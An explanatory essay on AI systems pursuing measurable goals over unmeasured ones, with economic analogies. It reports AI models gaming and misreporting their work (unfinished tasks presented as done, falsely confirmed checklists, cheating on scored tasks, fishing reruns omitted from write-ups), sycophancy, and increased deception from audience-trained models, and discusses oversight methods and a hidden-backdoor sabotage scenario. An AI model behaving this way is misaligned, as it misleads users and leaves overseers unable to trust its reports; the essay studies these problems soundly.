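People who use AI systems for difficult jobs catch them misreporting their work, even outside staged tests. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described many such cases in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. His impression was that AI systems were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially where the work was hard to check. If he is right, the premise that AI strengthens the pursuit of measured goals more than unmeasured ones already holds for tools people use every day.

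### Unfinished work that looked finished

Greenblatt asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that a user could interrupt it partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the program's functions but left the program running on the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the restructuring, it said it hadn't.

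On large jobs, Opus 4.5 often skipped the harder parts and then listed many things it had done, sometimes with tick marks. With the next model, Opus 4.6, he saw fewer unfinished jobs but more cheating. On some types of very hard task, it cheated in well over half of his attempts. He once had a model merge several solutions to a problem with a numerical score. He spent time tuning the result before he learned that one of the solutions had got its high score by blatantly cheating. The model identified the cheating as soon as he asked, but hadn't mentioned it before.

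Having a second AI system review the work helped, but the write-ups convinced some of the reviewers too. Occasionally a reviewer missed the exact kind of cheating that Greenblatt had told it to look for. Runs that cheated tended to achieve less but look better, so a reviewer's score could be a poor guide to real progress. He also noticed that final reviews seemed less reliable when a project had already used regular AI reviews to decide what to work on. He suspected Goodhart's law, with one AI system optimizing for another's judgement as a proxy.

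His attempts to fix the early stopping resemble the repairs in Christiano's 2021 story. When he told Opus 4.5 to be thorough, it often stopped early anyway. When he gave it a checklist, it skipped steps or cited time limits that didn't exist. He then blocked it from finishing until it wrote a sentence saying it had completed the whole checklist, and it sometimes wrote the sentence without completing the checklist. Smaller tasks and separate reviewers eventually fixed most of the problem, but they made the work slower and more bloated. He estimates that measures like these, each designed for one specific problem, solved about 80 percent of one aspect and 50 percent of another.

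This account is based on one expert's experience, mostly with two models from one company, and on what he had heard from others. He gives AI systems unusually hard tasks and often leaves them to work alone for long periods. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this behaviour. He guesses that training rewarded work that looked complete, because the graders couldn't easily check whether it was. He doesn't think the models were deliberately sabotaging anything. In many cases he couldn't tell whether a model had cut corners or just wasn't capable enough. He also didn't measure appearance and quality separately over time, so his claim about which is improving faster is an impression.

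Anthropic described a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, as its best-aligned so far on nearly every dimension it could measure. Greenblatt hadn't used that model but was sceptical. In his experience, bad behaviour appears mostly on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, and each new model raises that limit. A fixed set of tests therefore becomes easier with every release, so the failure rate can fall even if people who give each model the hardest work it can manage see no improvement.

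### What has happened since April

Greenblatt thought there was about a 70 percent chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI. He thought there was about a 45 percent chance that it would be virtually gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as close to the limits of future models as his were to the limits of Opus 4.6. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist where experts often disagree and checking an answer is hardly easier than producing it. He expected companies to fix the versions that are easy to notice, but was less confident that commercial pressure would fix the rest.

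Some evidence arrived halfway through the year, which ends in April 2027. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had to invent a method for training AI models that worked as well as one in a recent paper it had never seen, and could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's produced 15 percent of the paper's gain after the researchers accounted for how much it slowed training, and it seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to.

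Both models reported better results than this. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave chance more opportunities to produce a high score. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will typically be about 3 points above the method's average. Transcripts show that both models recognized that reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

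This makes complete elimination by April look somewhat less likely and suggests that the problem isn't limited to Anthropic's models. But the experiment used a single difficult task, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. The researchers could also check the work unusually well, because they knew how much the human-written method had achieved and could read the models' reasoning.

### An update that users liked

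Many people use AI systems for conversation and advice, where there are no tests to rerun. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. A week later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported complaints from users that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas.

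Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the good figures over the testers' vague unease, which it later called the wrong decision. It had also begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and it thought this had helped weaken another signal that had been limiting the flattery.

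OpenAI already knew that flattery was bad. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written rules for its models had an entire section against sycophancy. The testers had also warned OpenAI in time for it to act, so their unease was, by a broad definition, quite a good measure. OpenAI gave their unease less weight than the numbers because it was hard to state precisely.

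OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it, which was a very fast correction for a product with so many users. The software developer Willison (2025) found OpenAI's first explanation thin, but compared the fuller one that came later to a good engineering report after an outage. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay a release, even when the figures looked good.

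The correction was fast partly because the failure was obvious. Hundreds of millions of people could try the model, and its worst answers were absurd enough to share. A version that flattered people half as much might have passed the same tests and pleased the same trial users without causing an outcry. The new tests should make this less likely if they detect mild flattery as well as the kind that made the news.

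### Conversations that people rate highly

The best evidence on milder cases comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The two lead authors work at Anthropic, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might lead this person to believe that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

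It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone really values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. For instance, they looked for conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or a user handed over most of their personal decisions. To protect privacy, AI models rated the conversations, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. On a test set, over 95 percent of their ratings were within one level of the human ones. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, so the figures below are rough.

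| What the ratings found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
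| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

Severe cases of potential reality distortion are rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. The figures for signs of actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

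The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. When the transcript contained signs of actual harm, ratings varied with the type of harm. Users who had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it, gave much lower ratings than average. Users who had adopted a false belief gave higher ratings than average.

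People therefore gave lower ratings to the harms they recognized and higher ratings to one they didn't. Training models on these ratings would probably lead to fewer regretted messages but make the models more likely to confirm false beliefs. Few studies come so close to observing the mechanism in Christiano's argument.

The comparison is observational, though. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply. Companies also don't train on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. They generated 32 replies to each conversation. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering replies were. Anthropic's training signal was therefore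 better than users' ratings, but it didn't discourage disempowering replies either.

Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Some of this increase could be an illusion, because people may leave less feedback about plain mistakes as models make fewer of them, which would make troubling personal conversations a larger share of the rated ones. The rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't explain all of the increase. The researchers couldn't identify the cause.

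Their measure also misses disempowerment that develops across many conversations. Privacy rules limited them to one conversation at a time, so they chose a form of disempowerment they could detect in a single conversation. If someone gradually stopped making up their own mind over 200 conversations that each looked harmless, the measure would count all 200 as harmless.

### Equal benchmark scores, unequal work

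Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI combines many of these into a single index, but it has also begun to test models on its own employees' work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used checklists of what Epoch would expect from a human employee.

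The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, say that a manager would have rejected each piece of their work or sent it back for changes. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models instead of a mistake in its setup. A reader who didn't know how the experiment worked could easily have believed it.

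*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round, held in November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent on the graded work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. None of the six models in this round reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models preferred their own output to better human work, which helps explain why they tended to settle for their first attempts. An AI reviewer with the same preference wouldn't correct this, and such shared errors matter a great deal when people use AI-written reports as evidence.

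The October results also suggest that the index is a poor guide to differences between the best models. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index then, but the two were level on the graded work. Still, the October round had only 11 tasks, so a different choice of tasks could change a 17-point gap considerably.

These results don't support the idea that only appearances are improving. The index score rose from 166 for Fable 5.1 to 174 for Fable 5.2, which was a record according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The average for graded work rose from 65 to 82 percent, although the two rounds may not be exactly comparable. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. The evaluation group METR found rapid progress too, even on tasks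 that are hard to score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### What it took to find the gaps

Someone found every one of these gaps, usually within months and in one case within days. That is a reason for optimism, and so is the fact that Greenblatt could often learn the truth by asking a model directly. The inspector in Christiano's 2021 story can't do that, because the AI systems there give answers that are useless as evidence. Current systems are a long way from that, so people who want to check their work should question them directly while the answers are still useful.

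But in most of these cases, the checking relied on skilled people. Owen and Bye say a human would need to check all of an AI system's research carefully, which reduces the value of having the system do the research. Epoch's staff could grade graphics and articles because they make such things themselves. Catalini and colleagues expect this shortage of checking to get worse, and methods for overseeing models more capable than their supervisors are meant to prevent that.

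A list of known gaps also can't show how many remain unknown. If two people look for flaws independently, their results can be used to make a rough estimate. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws in a model's work, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws, so 15 is probably about half of the total, or 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are still missing. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to see, because both reviewers will miss them. The expert testers at OpenAI and the users who tried the update judged it quite differently, and a company that had asked only the users would have had no warning.

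As models improve, their remaining weaknesses also become harder to describe. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, called Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he adds that its gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. A pessimist would expect this because developers fix the faults that people can name, but an optimist would expect it too, because simple errors should disappear first in any system that is really improving.

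Greenblatt's forecast suggests a way to tell these explanations apart. If overselling becomes rare by April 2027 on work that people can check quickly, researchers could check whether it has also become rarer on work that takes a panel of experts weeks to judge. A similar fall would suggest that the models had become more honest in general. If overselling stayed as common on that work, the repairs would have removed mostly what the quick checks could catch.

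## Competition and the goods no one measures

A company that learns its AI system neglects something valuable can usually do something about it, but only by giving something else up. Premise 6 of the argument for drift is that companies that make this sacrifice lose ground to competitors.

Suppose ten companies sell AI tutoring for $12 a month. Each spends $10 of that on whatever raises quiz results and $2 on keeping children curious. Parents can see only the price and the quiz results. One company stops spending the $2 and cuts its price to $10. Its quiz results are still as good as anyone's, so parents switch to it, and the other nine lose customers until they do the same. All ten now charge $10, and each has roughly the customers it started with. If parents would have paid $5 a month for the curiosity, they have saved $2 and lost something worth $5. But a company that restored the spending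 would have to charge $12 for a product that looked to parents just like its rivals' at $10.

Nobody in this example has to be greedy. All ten managers might prefer the old arrangement, but none can restore it alone. The same thing can happen with investors, who see this quarter's profits, and with voters, who see a candidate's speeches.

### When buyers know they can't judge

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analyzed what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers know only the average. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and 50% more to buyers. Every car should be sold. But at a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $5,000 to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $10,000. If the price falls to $7,500, the owners of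 the better cars drop out, and the remaining cars are worth an average of only $5,625 to buyers. The same thing happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

Akerlof concluded that dishonest trade does harm beyond the losses of the people it cheats, because it also drives honest sellers out of business. A seller who offers better goods gets little of the benefit, since buyers can't tell which goods are better and the improvement mostly raises the reputation of the whole group of sellers.

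Unlike Akerlof's buyers, the parents in the tutoring example don't suspect anything. Suspicious buyers stop buying, which gives honest sellers a strong reason to find a way to prove their quality. The parents keep buying, so the market looks healthy and no seller has much reason to prove anything.

### Contractors who cut too much

Hidden quality can also suffer when a supplier has no rival to undercut. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, consider a government that can run a prison with its own employees or pay a contractor to run it. The contract can't cover everything that might happen, so the contractor, like Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, can neglect whatever the contract leaves out.

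In their model, a manager who puts effort *e* into cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but reduces quality by *b*(*e*). The best level of effort for everyone together maximizes *c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) − *e*. A contractor keeps the savings and doesn't bear the loss of quality, so the contractor maximizes *c*(*e*) − *e*. A government employee needs permission to make the change, has to bargain over its net benefit, and gets at most half of it. The table shows the results if *c*(*e*) is 4√*e* and *b*(*e*) is 2√*e*.

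| Who decides | Effort | Savings | Quality lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seeking the best overall result | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Private contractor | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Government employee | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |

The contractor saves the most money, but loses so much quality that the savings are not worth the effort. If less quality were lost, the contractor would do better than the employee, who has little reason to try. Contractors also have at least as much reason as employees to improve quality, because they can negotiate a higher price for it. Hart and colleagues therefore predict that private provision will always be cheaper, but that its quality could be higher or lower. They favour it for collecting garbage, where there is little quality to lose, and for making weapons, whose performance a contract can specify, but oppose it for maximum-security prisons.

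Their evidence on prisons is suggestive but limited. Private prisons in the United States were perhaps 10 percent cheaper, mostly because they paid guards less. When Tennessee compared three prisons over fifteen months, the private one reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, and the two public ones reported 21 and 51. The state still rated all three very highly, and the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. At a private detention centre in New Jersey, the company had hired former warehouse guards. When a riot began in 1995, they ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

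Hart and colleagues also show that competition solves the problem when customers can judge quality for themselves and choose among many suppliers. A supplier who cuts quality then has to accept a lower price, and so makes only the cuts that save more than the lower price loses. They thought customers could judge most goods well enough, and plausibly education too, but probably not health care.

### Deaths in nursing homes

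American nursing homes are a good test of that last doubt. Many have been bought by private equity firms, which buy companies, often with borrowed money, and try to make high returns for their investors. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought. The data cover 4.2 million short-stay patients, usually recovering after hospital treatment, who were covered by Medicare, the government's insurance.

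In a simple comparison of the same homes before and after a purchase, the patients' death rate rose by about 2 percent. But the homes had also begun to take healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To deal with this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that patients tend to choose a home near where they live. People who happen to live closer to a home owned by private equity are more likely to go there, and don't appear to be any sicker or healthier than people who live further away. Suppose living closer raised the share of patients who went to such a home by 20 percentage points, and raised the whole group's death rate by 0.2 points. Going there would then raise a patient's risk of death by 1 point, since only a fifth of the group changed homes because of the distance.

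Measured this way, deaths during the stay or the following 90 days were 11 percent higher, so for every 100 patients who would have died at homes with other owners, about 111 died at these. No family could have seen this increase, because some patients die at every home and nobody knows which of them would have lived elsewhere.

Staffing is one likely reason. After a purchase, nursing assistants, who help patients move, keep them clean and talk to them, worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses, who do the more medical work, and seem to have kept up the quality of care for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were mainly among patients at relatively low risk. The homes' interest payments also more than tripled after a purchase.

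The buyers chose which homes to buy, so the study can't show what would happen at a randomly chosen one. Some patients may have benefited slightly. Gupta and colleagues also warn that banning such purchases might discourage people from opening new homes.

The government's public quality ratings for these homes also fell, so they reflected the decline. But earlier research had found that patients respond weakly or not at all to such ratings. Most patients go to the nearest home, and the government provides about 75 percent of the revenue. Care got worse mainly at homes that relied more on Medicare. Another study, which Gupta and colleagues cite, found that private equity firms increased nurse staffing where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. This case is therefore good evidence that a strong profit motive can damage a good that customers can't see, but it doesn't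 show that competition was to blame, and more competition might have helped.

### The production web

AI researcher Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains the best-known story in which competition itself does the damage. Companies start using AI software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do most of their work. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies trade with each other so quickly that they form a "production web", which needs nothing from companies outside it. They give their workers generous retirement packages and replace them with software and robots.

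For a long time people are delighted, because goods are cheap and plentiful. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Courts can't help much, since they judge competition cases by harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, and humanity dies out.

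Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business, and the strict ones have to relax their rules or lose influence. Every version ends the same way, and Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going, and they reach the restaurant no matter who is in front. Fixing or shutting down one company would therefore achieve little, so Critch wants researchers to look for ways to reduce the competitive pressure as well. Critch adds that similar processes can be good, such as competition among private regulators to find better ways of controlling AI.

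The story depends heavily on how much it costs a company to hold back. Suppose companies start at the same size and grow by reinvesting their profits at the same rate of return. If one company spends 5 percent of its profits on protecting people and its rivals spend nothing, then by the time the rivals have grown 10,000-fold, it will have grown about 6,300-fold, which hardly drives it out. A company that spends half its profits that way will have grown only 100-fold and will be a hundredth of its rivals' size. So a company can keep up a cheap precaution for a very long time under competition, but not an expensive one. Critch's companies gain mostly from speed, and waiting for a human to approve each decision could lose them much of that gain.

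Something besides competition also goes wrong in the story: the companies' real objectives come from their training, and owners can't read them. If the AI systems were trying to do what shareholders wanted, it is hard to see why they would let the shareholders run out of water. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a stronger case that people could lose control even without such a failure.

### Models trained to win an audience

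El and Zou (2025) tested a small part of this mechanism in *Moloch's Bargain*. The title refers to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the god Moloch as a symbol for systems that everyone hates but nobody can leave. El and Zou had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

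For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty people simulated by another language model each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. The trained models then competed against their untrained selves on new material, while a stronger model checked the messages for deception. For elections and social media, the check in the table below was for figures that weren't in the source. All the results come from the second method.

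| Contest | Model | Share won against untrained version | Messages with deception, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases. After training, one model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 27 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 percent for Llama.

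El and Zou's own summary sounds more alarming. For example, they report that a 6.3 percent gain in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. But the two figures come from different training methods, and the rise was from 2.3 to 2.6 deceptive pitches in a hundred. Their election figures also come from different training runs. Only the social media figures, including a 189 percent rise in disinformation, come from a single run, and Llama's disinformation fell in the same contest.

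The simulated audience is a further limitation. Its members had short biographies based on fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced these with plain descriptions of age, income and education, misleading sales pitches and populist language still increased on average. Invented numbers in campaign statements did not increase, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour on social media became slightly less common.

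They also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 percent. This result closely matches the simulation and shows that the gain in persuasion was real. It doesn't show that people would go on rewarding the deception, because, like the simulated customers, they only read the pitch and had no chance to receive the watch case, find that it wasn't silicone and return it. El and Zou accept that real users might be better informed and penalize invented claims. So the experiment is fair evidence that training on an audience's first impressions can increase deception somewhat, but it leaves out most of what normally keeps sellers honest.

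### What markets can repair

Buyers have always had more than first impressions to go on. Akerlof ended his paper with a list of remedies. A guarantee makes the seller pay for bad quality. A brand name lets customers retaliate by not buying from that brand again. Restaurant chains do well along highways because travellers who don't know the town still know what the chain serves. Licences show that a doctor or a barber has met some standard. Online reviews have since made it much easier for customers to warn each other.

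The threat of losing customers can deter a company from cutting quality even when customers are slow to notice. Suppose a company earns $10 a year from each customer and could earn another $3 by secretly cutting quality. Over twenty years, if customers find out after five years and leave, the company gains $15 from the cut and loses $150. The cut pays only if customers take more than fifteen years to find out. But for an owner who plans to sell the company after five years, it pays whenever customers take more than five years to find out, unless the buyer sees the problem and offers less. So who owns a company, and for how long, matters as well as how many competitors it has.

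Certification can help with goods that customers never learn to judge, as long as someone can write down what to check. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for prisons when Hart and colleagues wrote. An inspector can verify its rules on food, which covered calories and the time between meals. But the standards allowed guards to use force only "as a last resort", which leaves most of the judgement to the guards.

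Business failure is another remedy. A company that neglects something its success depends on will eventually shrink or go bankrupt, and a better one can take its place, even if nobody works out what the first one did wrong. This is an advantage over a government department, which can carry on for decades despite similar neglect. But business failure doesn't protect goods that a company can neglect without harming its own success. A nursing home with too few assistants can fill its beds for years, and a tutoring company can keep attracting pupils for years even if the ones it teaches lose their curiosity.

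Together these remedies work well for anything that customers experience fairly soon and can trace to the seller, like a watch case or a hamburger. That includes much of what people buy and many of the AI failures that users complain about. The remedies also work for some goods that no single customer can see, but only if someone pools the records and someone else acts on the result. Researchers pooled the nursing home records, but patients had mostly ignored the ratings. A regulator or an insurer might do better, because it pays for thousands of patients and can compare the homes.

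Rivals can also help reveal hidden losses by doing things differently. Gupta and colleagues could measure the effect of private equity only because patients could also go to nursing homes with other owners. If every home had already cut its staff to the same level, the extra deaths would have looked like the normal death rate. Competition is most useful for discovering these losses while some competitors still refuse to make the same cuts, and it may be driving those competitors out of the market.

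Markets protect a good much less when its loss takes decades to notice, because by then customers can no longer switch. They also do little to protect it when customers have come to want the measure itself, as many law school applicants do with rankings. Those applicants would avoid a low-ranked school even if they fully understood what it offered.

Competition would fail to provide some goods even if buyers could see everything, because the loss falls mostly on other people. Someone who enjoys a false but entertaining post gets what they wanted, and the damage to public debate is spread over everyone. A voter who spends a weekend checking a candidate's figures gives up their own time and has only one vote among millions. Better information for customers isn't enough to protect goods like these, and people need a rule that binds all the competitors at once. OpenAI already had a rule of this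 kind for its own customers. It rejected El and Zou's attempt to train a model on campaign statements through its service, but accepted their jobs for sales and social media.

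## Can measurement improve as fast as AI does?

A tutoring company that spends $2 a month on keeping each child curious loses customers because parents can't see what the money buys. If an AI system could show parents the benefit, the company could charge for it. Optimists expect this to happen for many neglected goods, since the technology that helps people pursue measured goals can also help them measure. If they are right, premise 4 of the argument for drift, that measurement doesn't catch up, is false.

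### The optimists' reply

Rohin Shah replied to Christiano's 2019 post that people would plausibly use AI to reason better too. A police chief who can't tell why reported crime fell could ask an AI system and get a sound explanation. In the newsletter *Why AI risk might be solved*, Shah summarized conversations in which he and three other researchers said they expected AI safety to work out "by default". They thought sudden jumps in AI progress were relatively unlikely. If they are right, people will have time to use each generation of AI tools to help check the next.

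John Maxwell suggested trying many measurements and keeping whichever generalizes best. This could shorten even a thirty-year wait. Researchers have already followed several groups of children into middle age, so an AI system could search their school records for early signs that a child will still like learning as an adult. If it proposes 1,000 signs and all of them are useless, about 50 will still pass a test that a useless sign passes 5 percent of the time, but only two or three of those will pass again with a second group of children. Old records can therefore weed out most lucky guesses, but they can't show whether a sign works for children who learned from AI tutors, or whether it will keep working once schools start teaching to it.

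In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, relied on the broader principle that judging work is usually easier than doing it. He pointed out that football fans can tell who is winning, and that people who could never build a phone can tell a good one from a bad one. If this holds for research, AI systems could do most of the work while people judge it.

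His most interesting evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while its four reviewers might spend 12 hours on it in total. When two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time. If each had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have agreed 62.5 percent of the time. The reviewers were detecting something real, but their agreement was only about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect, and two committees can agree to accept a paper that is wrong.

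Leike also gives exceptions. Customers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what the label promises, and the market is full of bad ones. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to judge than honest work. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this trick would approve the code.

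A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* thinks such cases defeat the whole principle. They argue that selecting research that looks promising to a reviewer also selects research that fools the reviewer, so judging research isn't easier than producing it when Goodhart's law is the main difficulty. Another commenter replied that it's very unclear how big a problem Goodhart's law is for this kind of research.

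The answer depends partly on what share of the proposals reaching a reviewer are good. If half are good, a reviewer who accepts every good proposal and 1 percent of bad ones will accept a set that is 99 percent good. If an AI system generates thousands of ideas and only one in a thousand is good, about 9 percent of what the same reviewer accepts will be good. Leike's principle can be true and still not be enough, because AI makes bad proposals easier to produce as well as good ones.

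### Critics, debates and smaller parts

AI-assisted measurement means using AI systems to observe, check or evaluate outcomes, including the work of other AI systems. In the simplest method, a model acts as a critic by listing possible flaws in a piece of work, and a person decides which are real. Leike reports that people with a critic's help found 50 percent more flaws than people without it, even though the critic was no better than a human at the task.

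A critic might also fail to mention flaws it can detect. Leike's team looked for this by comparing models' ability to tell flawed answers from good ones against their ability to point out the flaws. The gap was surprisingly small, but it didn't shrink as models got larger, which Leike found worrying.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. The judge doesn't have to check everything. Suppose the systems disagree about the total of 1,024 payments. Each gives a subtotal for each half. They must disagree about at least one half, so they divide that half again, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single payment. The judge checks one receipt instead of 1,024, and a system that lied about the total must also have lied about that payment.

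Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, while the debaters could read and quote them. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. This is a strong result, but the judges could see which quotations were genuine, and a debate about whether Alice's policies will give Bob a good life has no comparable text to quote.

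The other main method is to divide a task into parts small enough for people to check, with AI help where they need it. This works well when the parts are fairly independent, but errors add up. If a safety report rests on 100 claims and each check is right 99 percent of the time, the chance that all 100 checks are right is only 37 percent. In Leike's plan, which combines several of these ideas, people use AI systems to help them judge work, train better systems on those judgements, and use those systems to help judge harder work. This only has to continue until people can supervise a lot of useful safety research done by AI, and Leike doesn't expect it to continue indefinitely.

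Measurement may keep up with AI more easily in some areas of research than in others. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* singles out the difficulty of evaluation and argues that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. Current AI reviewers also have faults. Greenblatt found that polished write-ups persuaded some of them.

### When the checker is weaker

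A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* suggests using today's models, which the commenter considers "pretty smart and very aligned", to monitor the next generation. If that works, each generation can monitor the one after it. But if each handover succeeds 95 percent of the time, ten in a row succeed only about 60 percent of the time.

Engels and colleagues studied such chains in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They treated oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system trying to misbehave without being caught, and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means the stronger player should win about ten games out of eleven. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed with a 400-point gap in general ability.

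| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| War games | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap grows. But in these games, the stronger system always works against its overseer, and a system that sometimes cuts corners but isn't trying to deceive anyone should be easier to supervise. The difference between the games also suggests that people can do much better by choosing a form of oversight that suits a weaker judge.

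A check can fail even when the checker makes no mistake. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, illustrates this with prime numbers in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* An old test for whether a number *n* is prime is to pick a smaller number *a* and compute the remainder when *aⁿ* is divided by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, then *n* passes. Every prime passes, and most non-primes that pass with one choice of *a* fail with a second. But a rare kind of non-prime, called a Carmichael number, passes for every choice of *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

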